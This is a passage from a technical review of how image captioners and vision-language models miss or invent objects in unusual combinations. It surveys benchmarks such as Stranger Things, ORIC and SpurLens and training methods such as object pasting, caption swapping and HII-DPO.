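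Generators also add objects that nobody requested. If a person appears behind the dog, a caption that mentions the person is correct, and the scene is a less unusual setting for a skateboard. *Stranger Things* used detection models to check for missing and unrequested objects, and kept only 44.6% of its generated scenes.

Automatic checks can introduce another bias, since a detector may also rely on context. If it misses skateboards beside dogs, it will reject many good pictures of that pair and keep only those with the most obvious skateboards. This will make the rare combination too easy a test for the captioner. People should therefore check at least a sample of the rejected pictures as well as the accepted ones.

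### What people see and what they mention

People who check the images should list what they see before anyone tells them what to look for. If we ask "Is there a skateboard?", they may search for one and accept a shape they would not otherwise have recognised. *Stranger Things* used this kind of free listing in a pilot study to test whether its generated objects were recognisable.

Every picture has to meet the same standard. If we discard unclear skateboards beside dogs but keep unclear ones beside people, the check creates a difference between the two groups. The simplest approach is to discard the whole comparison set when one picture fails, which also keeps the sizes and positions of the objects matched.

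A good caption may leave out a visible object. ROME wrongly flagged some captions for leaving out a tiny person in the background, and such cases made up 29% of its false alarms. We therefore need a second group of people to caption the same pictures under the same instructions as the model, such as a request for one short sentence.

Yu and colleagues found 219 mistakes in COCO's human captions, including omissions, typing errors and wrong names. One caption mentioned a green bus but not the other vehicle in the picture. These examples do not show how often people omit objects, because ROME found them by looking for captions that disagreed with a model.

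Suppose people's captions for the dog and skateboard pictures omit the skateboard 10% of the time, and the model's captions omit it 40% of the time. At least some of the model's omissions are then hard to explain as reasonable choices about what to mention. If people also omitted it 40% of the time, we could not tell from the captions alone whether the model had failed to recognise it. The same people should also caption the comparison pictures, since they may mention a skateboard more often when it is beside a dog because the combination is unusual.

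Captions written by people also help check whether a model hallucinated an object. If several of them mention a leash that the test's creators had not noticed, a model that mentions the leash probably didn't make it up.

### Showing that a combination is unseen

A new test image can still show a combination of objects that the model was trained on. A new picture of a dog on a skateboard can't have been in the training data, but thousands of similar pictures may have been.

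Proving that a combination is unseen requires searching all the text and images used to train every part of the captioner, as it does for the held-out splits of COCO.

Searching a sample of the training captions is not enough to show that a combination is unseen. Suppose a search of 10 million random captions from a collection of 2 billion finds no dog with a skateboard. We can then be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10 million. The full collection could still contain up to about 600 such captions, which could be plenty for a model to learn from.

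The "never co-occurring" pairs in *Stranger Things* are absent from COCO's 117,266 labelled training photographs, so they are new to a detector trained only on COCO. But the benchmark also tests models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images, which may include these pairs.

Even when the training data is unknown, a low-PMI test can show that a model recognises or names the same object less reliably in unusual combinations. With clear pictures and the controls above, this would be good evidence that the model relies too much on context. It would not show how the model learned to do so, or whether the pair appeared in its training data.

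A model may perform well on these pairs because it trained on many examples of them. Calculating PMI from several unrelated datasets, and keeping only the pairs that are rare in all of them, would make this less likely.

Publishing the pictures creates another problem because developers can then train on them. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason to automate the process. With a procedure for making pictures instead of a fixed set, researchers can test each generation of models on new object pairs and new pictures.

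## How current models handle objects in atypical scenes

The newest study of objects in atypical scenes is *Stranger Things* (November 2026). It tests object detectors, image classifiers and one VLM that lists objects instead of writing captions, so its results concern recognition and may not apply to captioning. Researchers have tested models on deliberately odd images since at least WHOOPS! (2023), but a model can fail on an odd image for many reasons. A gap between a model's scores in typical and atypical scenes is better evidence that it relies on an object's surroundings.

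### Objects with unusual companions

The study first sorts real COCO photographs into typical and atypical scenes. For each object category, it ranks the other categories by normalised PMI and counts the top fifth as typical companions and the bottom fifth as atypical ones. For a toaster, for example, a microwave is typical and a car is atypical. A photograph of a toaster is typical if it contains at least one typical companion and no atypical ones, and atypical if it contains at least one atypical companion and no typical ones. After balancing, the set contained 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs, covering 64 of the 80 categories.

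The researchers also generated 5,523 scenes, each showing a main object with up to five companions that are either all typical or all atypical. In most cases a small language model planned the layout and wrote a caption giving each object's position. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large then drew the scene up to three times, stopping once a segmentation model found every requested object. Some scenes pair the main object with things that never appear with it in COCO's training photographs.

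The table gives average precision for the detectors (Co-DINO and Grounding DINO) and F1 for the classifiers built on DINOv3, an encoder trained on unlabeled images. Both measures fall when a model misses an object or reports an absent one, so they do not separate omission from hallucination. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Photographs, typical | Photographs, atypical | Generated, typical | Generated, atypical | Generated, never paired in COCO |
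|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO (small version) | 53.2 | 44.0 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Grounding DINO | 57.7 | 51.4 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| DINOv3, only the last layer trained | 71.8 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 39.6 | 38.9 |
| DINOv3, fully fine-tuned | 79.8 | 74.3 | 89.7 | 67.5 | 62.6 |

On the photographs, the gap was 9.5 points for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a version trained on more data. A larger Co-DINO had the smallest gap, 5.4 points. On the generated scenes, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the VLM, had smaller gaps than the other models. Its scores are hard to compare with the rest because it answered two prompts, one for main objects and one for small ones, and software matched its words to COCO's categories.

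Companion objects affected the fine-tuned DINOv3's score more than backgrounds did. It scored 92.0 on single objects against an unusual background and 91.3 against a natural one. With four companions, it scored 88.6 when they were typical and 48.0 when they were atypical, so crowding alone can't explain the drop. The scoring method may exaggerate the drop, because an object counted as recognised only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 50%, and a classifier that has learned the training counts will give unlikely objects lower probabilities.

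Pairs that never occur in COCO were not clearly harder than rare ones. Co-DINO scored 83.3 on scenes with these unseen pairs, which have one or two companions. This falls between its scores on atypical scenes with one companion (87.0) and two (79.0). We would not expect much difference, because more than half of the pairs in those atypical scenes are also missing from COCO.

Bad drawing is not the main cause of the errors either. When people listed what they saw, they named the main object in 98.3% of the scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of those where it appeared with objects it had never been paired with. On the same scenes, the fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. These scenes came from an earlier version of the benchmark that had passed fewer checks.

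The size of the gap in real photographs is less certain, partly because 28 of the 64 categories have fewer than three atypical photographs. If unusual companions cause the gap, a stricter definition of "typical" and "atypical" should widen it, but for the small Co-DINO the gap fell from 9.2 points with the top and bottom fifths to 4.9 with the top and bottom tenths. A looser definition, the top and bottom 30%, also reduced it, to 3.9. Some gap remained at all five cut-offs the researchers tried, but the fifths, which they used for their main results, tied for the largest. Choosing companions from Objects365's counts instead of COCO's reduced the gap from 9.2 to 8.1.

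*Stranger Things* calls the effect typicality bias and attributes it to the training images, from which models learn to predict objects based on what usually appears with them. The DINOv3 result with only the last layer trained fits this explanation because it suggests that the encoder's features already reflect which objects go together. Objects also have typical positions, such as riders above horses, and the researchers looked for an effect of unusual positions but found none they could measure.

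### Missing the unexpected and inventing the expected

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) measures omission and hallucination separately by asking VLMs 2,000 yes-or-no questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. Half of the questions concern objects that are present but unexpected. To find these, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph, asked whether one of the smaller objects was likely to be there too, and kept the smaller object if GPT-5 answered "no".

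The other half concern objects that are expected but absent. To choose these objects, the researchers found the most similar other photograph and picked the missing objects whose names CLIP matched best to it. They tested 18 VLMs and two detectors. They also asked four of the VLMs about randomly chosen objects, as a baseline for each kind of error.

| Model | Missed, random object | Missed, unexpected object | Invented, random object | Invented, expected object |
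|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5% | 28.1% | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1% | 25.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 19.1% | 31.2% | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Emu3-Chat | 32.8% | 51.3% | 2.7% | 18.8% |

Here "invented" means the model answered "yes" about an absent object. Both kinds of error rose in all four models, hallucination by a larger factor but from a much lower base.

Some of the rise in missed objects must come from size, because the unexpected objects were always among the smaller ones in the photograph. Li, Ling and colleagues report results by object size for both ORIC and POPE, so this effect can be estimated. GPT-5 recognised about 88% of the present objects in POPE and 72% of those in ORIC. If ORIC had POPE's mix of small, medium and large objects, GPT-5 would have recognised about 75%. Size therefore explains roughly a fifth of the difference for GPT-5, and nearly the same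 share for Qwen3-VL.

A model that wrongly reports an expected object may not be relying on the scene. One question asks about a sheep in a photograph of a cow, and a model that answers "yes" may have confused the two similar animals instead of inferring a sheep from the farm. Missing labels are a smaller concern, since people who checked 300 questions rejected only six, though they judged the conflict between object and scene to be borderline in 125.

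In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the photographs and correct answers from 50 POPE questions but changed the object each question asked about. For a photograph of a baseball field, for instance, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat. F1 fell from at least 96 to between 58 and 61 for the four models they tested. They argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop because the photographs are identical, but the new object may be smaller or harder to see than the old one.

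ORIC reveals differences between models that POPE does not. Nine of the VLMs scored between 86 and 89 on POPE, but their ORIC scores ranged from 65 for Emu3-Chat to 80 for Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-5 scored 79 on ORIC, but its rank just below Qwen3-VL-8B means little because the questions about present objects target GPT-5's own predictions about what a scene contains.

### Finding the cues behind the errors

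ORIC does not identify what in the scene misled the model. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, search for the responsible cue in four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
2. A detector ranks real photographs by how confidently it finds each cue.
3. A VLM answers three versions of "Is there a fire hydrant?" for the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking (100 at each end for COCO).
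4. The cue with the largest difference between the two groups becomes the result for that object and model.

They first run the search on photographs that contain the object, to measure how much more often the model misses it when the cue is absent. They then run it on photographs without the object, to measure how much more often the model wrongly reports it when the cue is present.

In a test of five VLMs on COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of the objects when the cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. The other four models' recognition rates dropped by 10.5 to 16.0 percentage points without the cue. Across all five, the rate of false "yes" answers ranged from 0.3% to 3.8% without the cue and from 6.8% to 21.8% with it.

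Picking the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model misses 12% of objects whether or not a cue is present. With 100 photographs in each group, chance gives the difference in miss rates a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the largest of 20 independent differences would average between 8 and 9 points. Real cues overlap, so the exaggeration is probably smaller. Hosseini and colleagues found larger gaps than a random baseline produced, which is good evidence that the effect exists, but several points of each average gap could still be due to chance.

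Warning the model solved only part of the problem. On a set of ImageNet photographs, naming the strongest cue in the prompt reduced Qwen2-VL's false "yes" answers when that cue was present from 9.5% to 4.8%, but it also lowered recognition of objects without their cues from 91.9% to 88.9%. Asking for a description of the image first reduced false "yes" answers further, to 4.0%, but lowered recognition to 82.3%. Both prompts seem to have made the model less likely to answer "yes" in general.

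Classifiers that used only a vision encoder's features had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, close to the full Qwen2-VL's 5.9 points on the same kind of photograph. Like the DINOv3 result, this suggests that part of the problem arises before the language model is involved.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, search a much larger collection, ReLAION-5B, for real images in which a VLM reports an absent object. In one version, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a VLM. In the other, an image generator starts from the same descriptions and adjusts each picture to minimise

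L = −log p_VLM("Yes" | picture, question) − log [1 − p_detector(object | picture)]

The loss is low when the VLM reports an object that a separate detector does not find. The generated images serve only as search queries. The system retrieves similar real images, keeps those in which the VLM reports the object but the detector does not, and searches for more like them. It then clusters the results so that a single odd photograph does not count as a systematic error.

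For PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, the search covered 380 kinds of object and found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. Many clusters reflect familiar associations, such as PaliGemma reporting a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Others, such as leopards reported in pictures of beads, are harder to predict from counts of objects in photographs. Augustin and colleagues note that "leopard beads" exist, so the association may come from text, although these pictures showed other kinds of beads.

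The system searched only where errors were expected, so these totals are not error rates. The main search also covers only hallucination. It provides strong evidence that such errors recur across many similar images, but without a matched set of typical scenes, it cannot show how much co-occurrence contributes to them. The images also caused errors in seven other VLMs, including one with 72 billion parameters, so the errors are not limited to small models.

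### Do newer and larger models have smaller gaps?

*Stranger Things* found that larger encoders do better. On the generated scenes, the gap fell from 16.5 points for the smallest OpenCLIP model to 11.0 for the largest, with all the OpenCLIP models trained on the same data. For DINOv3, it fell from 28.1 to 19.8. Qu and Xie also found that the gap shrank with model size in their tests of CLIP, but by less.

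The gap was larger in models trained on more data. For encoders of similar size, it was 10.8 points for CLIP and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which trained on five times as many image-text pairs. It also grew over three generations of DINO, from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9. The amount of data may not be the cause, because the later models also used data from different sources, and the DINO generations used different training methods.

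Among VLMs, the closest thing to a comparison across generations is SpurLens's results for Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, which came out in February 2026.

| Error | Qwen2-VL, with cue | Qwen2-VL, without cue | Qwen3.5, with cue | Qwen3.5, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object, COCO | 4.7% | 19.9% | 3.1% | 13.6% |
| Missed object, ImageNet | 1.6% | 8.3% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Invented object, COCO | 13.5% | 1.8% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
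| Invented object, ImageNet | 12.1% | 0.5% | 18.8% | 1.9% |

For both kinds of error, the newer model has smaller gaps on COCO but larger gaps on ImageNet. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their results to compare models directly, partly because the search can select a different cue for each model. The table is therefore weak evidence that the newer model is either better or worse.

A smaller gap may not mean that a model relies less on the scene. If the usual surroundings multiply the odds of recognising an object by a fixed factor, a model with better vision will make fewer errors in both typical and atypical scenes, and the gap in percentage points will shrink too. This seems to have happened with missed objects on COCO. The gap fell from 15.2 to 10.5 points, but for both models the odds of recognition were about five times as high with the cue as without it.

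Neuhaus and Hein tested two InternVL2.5 models on POPE with corrected labels. The larger model had a much smaller gap in percentage points between random and adversarial questions, but the surroundings multiplied the odds of a false "yes" by a similar factor in both models, 3.6 for the smaller and 3.0 for the larger. The larger model makes far fewer errors, but they are almost as concentrated in misleading scenes.

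Newer models do not consistently score higher on ORIC. LLaVA-1.6-13B, from January 2024, scored 88.1 on POPE and 74.4 on ORIC. Kimi-VL, from 2025, dropped further, from 87.6 to 71.6. Among the models that did well on POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest drop, at 8.5 points, followed by GPT-5 at 10.0.

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the most recent frontier model in these four studies, and Qwen3.5-9B is the most recent model of any kind. DO-Bench covers somewhat newer frontier models, but its main score does not measure the gap between typical and atypical scenes. The figures above therefore describe models up to early 2026, most of them small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and not the strongest systems of late 2026. The figures also come from lists of objects, detections and yes-or-no answers. SpurLens includes examples of the same errors in free descriptions but does not measure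 how often they occur.

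## Training on rebalanced or counterfactual object combinations

Unusual combinations can also be used for training. In the invented dataset, 120 pictures show a dog with a couch and only 3 show a dog with a skateboard. If a model saw the two pairs equally often during training, it could no longer lower its loss by guessing "couch" after "dog".

However, rebalancing can make a model less accurate on unclear photographs from the original source. For the blurred photograph of a dog, "couch" was the better answer because the prior favored it more strongly than the pixels favored "skateboard". A model trained on equal numbers of each would answer "skateboard" and be wrong on four out of five such photographs from that source. Any gain on unusual pictures therefore has to be weighed against results on ordinary ones.

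### Swapping objects in captions

Biten and colleagues rebalanced the text and left the pictures alone. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the captioner a list of object labels along with the image features. The labels come from COCO's annotations during training and from an object detector during testing.
2. Strip the adjectives from the objects in the caption, because "small black cat" would make no sense as "small black banana".
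3. Keep one object in the caption and replace another with a randomly drawn one.
4. Make the same replacement in the labels.

During training, a coin flip decides whether the captioner sees the original caption or an altered one.

For example, the caption "A brown dog is sleeping on an old couch" has the labels "dog" and "couch". Without adjectives, it becomes "A dog is sleeping on a couch". We keep the dog and replace the couch. For simplicity, suppose the only possible replacements are a chair, a clock and a skateboard, which appear with dogs in 60, 12 and 3 images.

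Biten and colleagues tried three ways of sampling the replacement object. Uniform sampling gives every object the same chance. Inverse-frequency sampling makes the chance proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of images that contain both the kept object and the candidate replacement. The third method also uses 1/M but updates the counts after every swap, so that a rare pair does not become common. For example, replacing the couch with the skateboard in an image of a dog raises the count for dog and skateboard from 3 to 4 and lowers the count for dog and couch from 120 to 119.

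| Replacement | Images with a dog | Uniform | Inverse frequency | Updated, after one swap to "skateboard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 60 | 33% | 4% | 5% |
| Clock | 12 | 33% | 19% | 24% |
| Skateboard | 3 | 33% | 77% | 71% |

For a pair that never occurs, 1/M is infinite, so the last two rules need a small added constant or some other exception.

The new caption is "A dog is sleeping on a skateboard", and the new labels are "dog" and "skateboard", but the image features still come from a picture of a couch. The captioner can only produce this caption by relying on the label over the picture.

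### Labels or resampling?

The table shows the percentage of captions that named an absent object (CHAIRs). AoA is a Transformer-based captioner. The models in the last two columns had a second stage of training on CIDEr scores.

| | Up-Down | AoA | Up-Down, CIDEr training | AoA, CIDEr training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.1 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| With labels | 6.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
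| With labels and the best resampling | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

After ordinary cross-entropy training, the labels alone account for 3.7 of the 4.2 points that Up-Down gained and 2.0 of the 2.9 that AoA gained. Up-Down's remaining half a point is about 25 of the 5,000 test captions. Some of it may come from extra training rather than the swaps, because the models trained on swapped captions started from already trained models, and Biten and colleagues report no control that had the same extra training on ordinary captions.

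Stripping the adjectives mattered for the updated rule. Without this step, Up-Down scored 6.5, no better than with the labels alone. Biten and colleagues suspect that the captioner linked phrases such as "cute little" to each new object.

They also tested which inputs the captioner relied on by setting one of them to zero. With only the image features, Up-Down named an absent object in 9.2% of captions without resampling and 9.8% with the updated rule. With only the labels, the updated rule lowered the rate from 35.8% to 20.2%. Resampling therefore taught the captioner to make better use of the labels but not of the image features. The captions still depend on the detector's labels being correct, and detectors also do worse when objects appear in unusual combinations.

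More accurate labels would help. When COCO's annotations replaced the detector's labels, Up-Down's rate was 4.5% without resampling and 3.6% with it, and AoA's rates were 4.4% and 2.7%. However, CHAIR uses the same annotations to decide which objects are present, so these models received as input much of the information used to score them.

The test images came from the standard COCO split, so none of these results measure performance on unseen combinations. Biten and colleagues separately examined the 23.6% of test images that contain a pair of objects occurring together fewer than 200 times. The original models hallucinated in about 2% more of their captions on these images than overall, and the updated rule helped more. But not all of these pairs are very rare. Nikolaus and colleagues counted "big cat" as a common pair, though it appears in the captions of only 184 training images.

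CHAIR also does not penalize omissions. For the photograph of the man on the beach with a clock, the retrained AoA generated "A man standing on a beach with a clock". The retrained Up-Down generated "A man standing on a beach near the ocean", which no longer mentions a nonexistent surfboard but leaves out the clock. Both captions get a perfect CHAIR score. Swapping nouns also leaves the verbs unchanged. In another picture, the retrained Up-Down correctly replaced "skateboard" with "traffic light" but described the man as "doing a trick" on it.

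### Pasting objects into training images

Adding the new object to the picture avoids the conflict between picture and caption. Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs with small companion objects pasted into them at random. On new images made the same way, the accuracy gap between images with common and rare companions fell from 10 points to 1. But on GenPairs, where a generator draws the whole scene, accuracy depended on PMI almost as much as it did after fine-tuning on unedited photographs.

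CLIP had apparently learned to handle one particular kind of edit. The correct answer in training was always the class of the original photograph, never the pasted object, so CLIP could do well by ignoring small cut-outs with sharp edges. That would also work on new pasted images, but not on a picture where a muffin and a rifle are both main subjects. A captioner that ignored the added object would leave it out of the caption. The 10-point gap was also measured on CLIP before any fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from training on ImageNet itself.

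*Stranger Things* found much better transfer, perhaps because its models had to recognise the pasted objects as well as the original ones. It tested two existing methods. Simple Copy-Paste takes cut-outs from real photographs, and X-Paste adds cut-outs from an image generator. Neither favours unusual pairs, so the study also introduced a rule that does, called Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS). The largest object in the picture is the anchor a, and the chance of pasting object j is

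P(j | a) ∝ exp[3.5 × (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2]

where NPMI is normalised PMI. In the invented dataset, NPMI is +0.41 for a dog with a couch and −0.20 for a dog with a skateboard, so AAS would paste a skateboard beside a dog about three times as often as a couch. It would paste an object that never appears with dogs about twelve times as often as a couch. AAS applies only to the last part of training, which also includes some fully generated scenes, and the final model averages the weights from before and after this stage.

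The table shows F1 scores for the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier. A gap is the score on typical scenes minus the score on atypical ones.

| Training | Photographs, atypical | Photographs, gap | Generated scenes, gap | Generated, never paired in COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3 | 5.5 | 22.2 | 62.6 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 75.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 86.5 |
| X-Paste | 76.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 | 95.0 |
| X-Paste with AAS | 76.8 | 3.9 | −0.8 | 96.1 |

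Nearly all of the improvement on generated scenes came from pasting objects without considering how unusual the pairs were, and AAS added little. The results for X-Paste and AAS are harder to interpret because their training included generated objects or scenes, some of them from the same generator that made the benchmark. Simple Copy-Paste used only real cut-outs, so its result is the best evidence that training on pasted images can help with images made in another way.

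The benefit was much smaller on real photographs. AAS with X-Paste raised the DINOv3 score by 2.5 points on atypical COCO photographs, compared with 28 on generated scenes. On atypical photographs from Objects365, the score was 32.2 after ordinary training, 32.3 with X-Paste and AAS, and 33.7 with Simple Copy-Paste. For the small Co-DINO detector, X-Paste with AAS reduced the gap from 6.3 to 1.0 on generated scenes, but only from 9.2 to 8.8 on COCO photographs. The expected drop on typical COCO photographs did not appear for DINOv3, which scored 80.6 with this combination and 79.8 without it.

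The gap between typical and atypical scenes can shrink because a model gets worse at both. Mosaic, which stitches several training images together, reduced Co-DINO's gap on COCO photographs to 6.4 points because the model's score fell more on typical scenes (7.1 points) than on atypical ones (4.3 points).

Removing co-occurring objects from training images helped less than varying which objects appeared together. When *Stranger Things* erased one kind of object from training photographs that contained exactly two kinds, the gap on generated scenes fell only from 20.0 to 18.2, and the gap on COCO photographs rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Erasing objects makes the remaining ones appear alone more often, but it adds no unusual combinations to the training data.

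The gain also depended on which part of the model was trained. When the DINOv3 encoder was frozen and only a final layer was trained, pasting raised the score on never-paired scenes from 38.9 to 70.1, compared with 96.1 for the fully trained model. Many VLMs keep their vision encoder frozen, so training only the later parts on unusual combinations may not be enough, though *Stranger Things* did not train any VLMs or captioners.

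### Preference pairs from pictures with an object removed

*HII-DPO* trains VLMs to stop naming expected objects that are absent. HII stands for "hallucination-inducing image", and the method finds such images as follows:

1. The detector Grounding DINO finds an object in a photograph, such as a sink in a kitchen.
2. The system masks the object and runs the detector again, repeating until the detector no longer finds it.
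3. The VLM describes the masked picture ten times.
4. The system keeps the picture if at least five descriptions mention the missing object.

The VLM then describes these pictures sentence by sentence, and the detector checks whether the objects it names are present. When one possible next sentence is accurate and another names an absent object, the two become a preference pair. For example, after "The kitchen has white cabinets", the preferred sentence might mention a kettle that is in the picture, while the rejected sentence mentions a missing sink.

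Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the original model as the reference. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log [p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)] − β log [p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the preferred sentence, y⁻ the rejected one, p_ref the frozen copy's probability, β a constant and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. All four probabilities depend on the masked picture and the description so far. Because both sentences follow the same text, the loss concerns only the point where the hallucination begins. Using whole descriptions instead left three times as many descriptions with an absent object (12.5% against 4.0%).

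The training images came from Visual Genome. For testing, the researchers made about 800 masked COCO images on which several VLMs all hallucinated the missing object. The table also includes SENTINEL, an earlier method that uses sentence-level preferences without these masked images, and a version of HII-DPO that masks random objects. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model and training | Ordinary photographs: descriptions naming an absent object | Masked pictures: descriptions naming the masked object | Masked pictures: "yes" when asked about it |
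|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 52.7 | 68.6 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, SENTINEL | 5.5 | 38.8 | 38.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random masking | 9.3 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, HII-DPO | 4.0 | 18.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 15.0 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, HII-DPO | 2.8 | 17.4 | 2.2 |

On ordinary photographs, SENTINEL did almost as well as HII-DPO, so most of the improvement there does not require counterfactual pictures. On the masked test, choosing pictures that mislead the model halved the rate of hallucinated descriptions compared with random masking.

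Qwen2.5-VL almost always answered correctly when asked about the masked object, yet named it in nearly half of its descriptions. On POPE, by contrast, InstructBLIP often answered yes when asked about absent objects that it would not have mentioned in a short caption. Yes-or-no questions can therefore understate or overstate how much a model hallucinates in its descriptions, although the masked test includes only pictures chosen because models hallucinated when describing them.

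The masked test uses the same kind of edit as training, so a model could improve on it by learning not to name what a mask might be hiding. When shown a park scene with the bench masked out, the retrained LLaVA described a tree trunk against a black background. The results on ordinary photographs, which have no masks, are better evidence that the model learned more than this response to masks. *HII-DPO* does not report results on pictures where the object has been removed and the gap filled by inpainting.

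The paper also does not report how many visible objects the descriptions still mention, so the training may have increased omissions. This could happen because the method rejects a sentence if its detector, Grounding DINO, cannot find an object that the sentence names, and Grounding DINO does worse on objects in atypical scenes. If it misses a real skateboard beside a dog, the training will discourage the VLM from mentioning that skateboard.

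### Contrasting two pictures

Some preference methods train the model to give the same description a higher probability with the original photograph than with an altered one. When the researchers added their masked pictures to SENTINEL's training in this way, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the masked object in only 8.6% of descriptions. Accuracy on VQAv2, a general set of questions about images, fell from 78.4% to 77.0%.

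They argue that this training also makes descriptions shorter and more cautious. If a description mentions a woman, a stove and a sink, and the altered picture lacks only the sink, the loss still lowers the probability of the whole description, including the parts about the woman and the stove.

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) identifies a mathematical flaw in the same objective. In the theory behind DPO, the reward for a response includes a term that depends only on the picture and the prompt. This term cancels when comparing two responses to the same picture, but not when comparing the same response across two pictures. The second case leaves an offset that varies between training examples, which the loss leaves out.

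Edited images can also help correct a model without retraining it. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) uses 25,000 edited COCO images to find directions in a model's features that are associated with hallucination, then removes those directions when the model runs.

### Learning from a model's own mistakes

Obliviate, a method from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, uses no edited pictures in training. The VLM describes pictures from its own training data, and software finds the phrases that name absent objects. Training then lowers the probability of those phrases while continuing to raise that of the correct text:

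L = −log p(correct text) + α log p(hallucinated phrases)

Training changes only the output layer, which holds about 2% of the parameters. Li, Zhou and colleagues chose this layer because classifiers applied to the model's internal state identified absent objects more reliably than the model's output did. They also found that in a picture with a remote control, the output layer gave higher scores to "TV" and "laptop" than to other absent objects.

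They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs with a black patch over one object, an edit that the training did not include. The model correctly said that the covered object was absent 49.0% of the time before training and 84.2% after. But its other reported scores imply that after training it also missed 18% of the objects in the unedited photographs, up from 4.6%. Overall accuracy still rose from 72% to 83%, so the change was more than a general shift towards answering "no".

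The benefit for descriptions was smaller in newer models. The share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 46.7% to 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 15.7% to 15.3% for Qwen2-VL-7B. HII-DPO reduced this share from 14.3% to 4.2% for the same Qwen model in a similar test.

### Too many pairs to cover

None of these studies reports a test on object pairs deliberately excluded from its own training data. The never-paired scenes in *Stranger Things* come closest, but those pairs are absent only from the original COCO photographs, and pasting can create them. The study also found that the improvement remained for classes absent from its generated training scenes, but pasting could still have combined those classes. Its models may therefore have done well on "never paired" objects because they had trained on pasted versions of the same pairs.

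COCO's 80 categories form only 3,160 pairs, so random pasting can cover most or all of them. A thousand objects form

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

Covering the pairs with 100 pictures each would take about 50 million pictures. Generated pictures also need checking. *Enhancing Vision-Language Compositional Understanding with Multimodal Synthetic Data* (2025) filters out potentially incorrect generated examples during training, and *Stranger Things* kept only 44.6% of its scenes. At that rate, a generator would have to produce about 112 million pictures to cover the pairs. Sets of three objects would be far harder to cover because there are more than 166 million.

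The task is somewhat easier because one picture can cover several pairs. A picture of ten objects contains 45 pairs, so 11,100 such pictures could in principle show every pair once. But they would be crowded, and one example of each pair would not cover different sizes, viewpoints and actions. Qu and Xie consider it intractable to balance all combinations in this way.

However, a model may not need to train on every pair. If its vector for a picture of a dog and a skateboard is the sum of a dog vector and a skateboard vector, and other pairs work the same way, then 1,000 object vectors are enough to represent all 499,500 pairs. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) prove in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that models with such additive representations can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. In their experiments, models developed these representations when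 the training data contained more varied combinations, and more data alone was not enough. CLIP and DINO did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that their representations are only partly additive.

Showing each object with a variety of others may therefore be enough. If each of 1,000 objects appeared with 20 others, training would cover 10,000 pairs, or 2% of all possible pairs. Researchers could test this by pasting only those pairs into a captioner's training images, adding the matching words to the captions, and then having the captioner describe real photographs of pairs from the other 98%.
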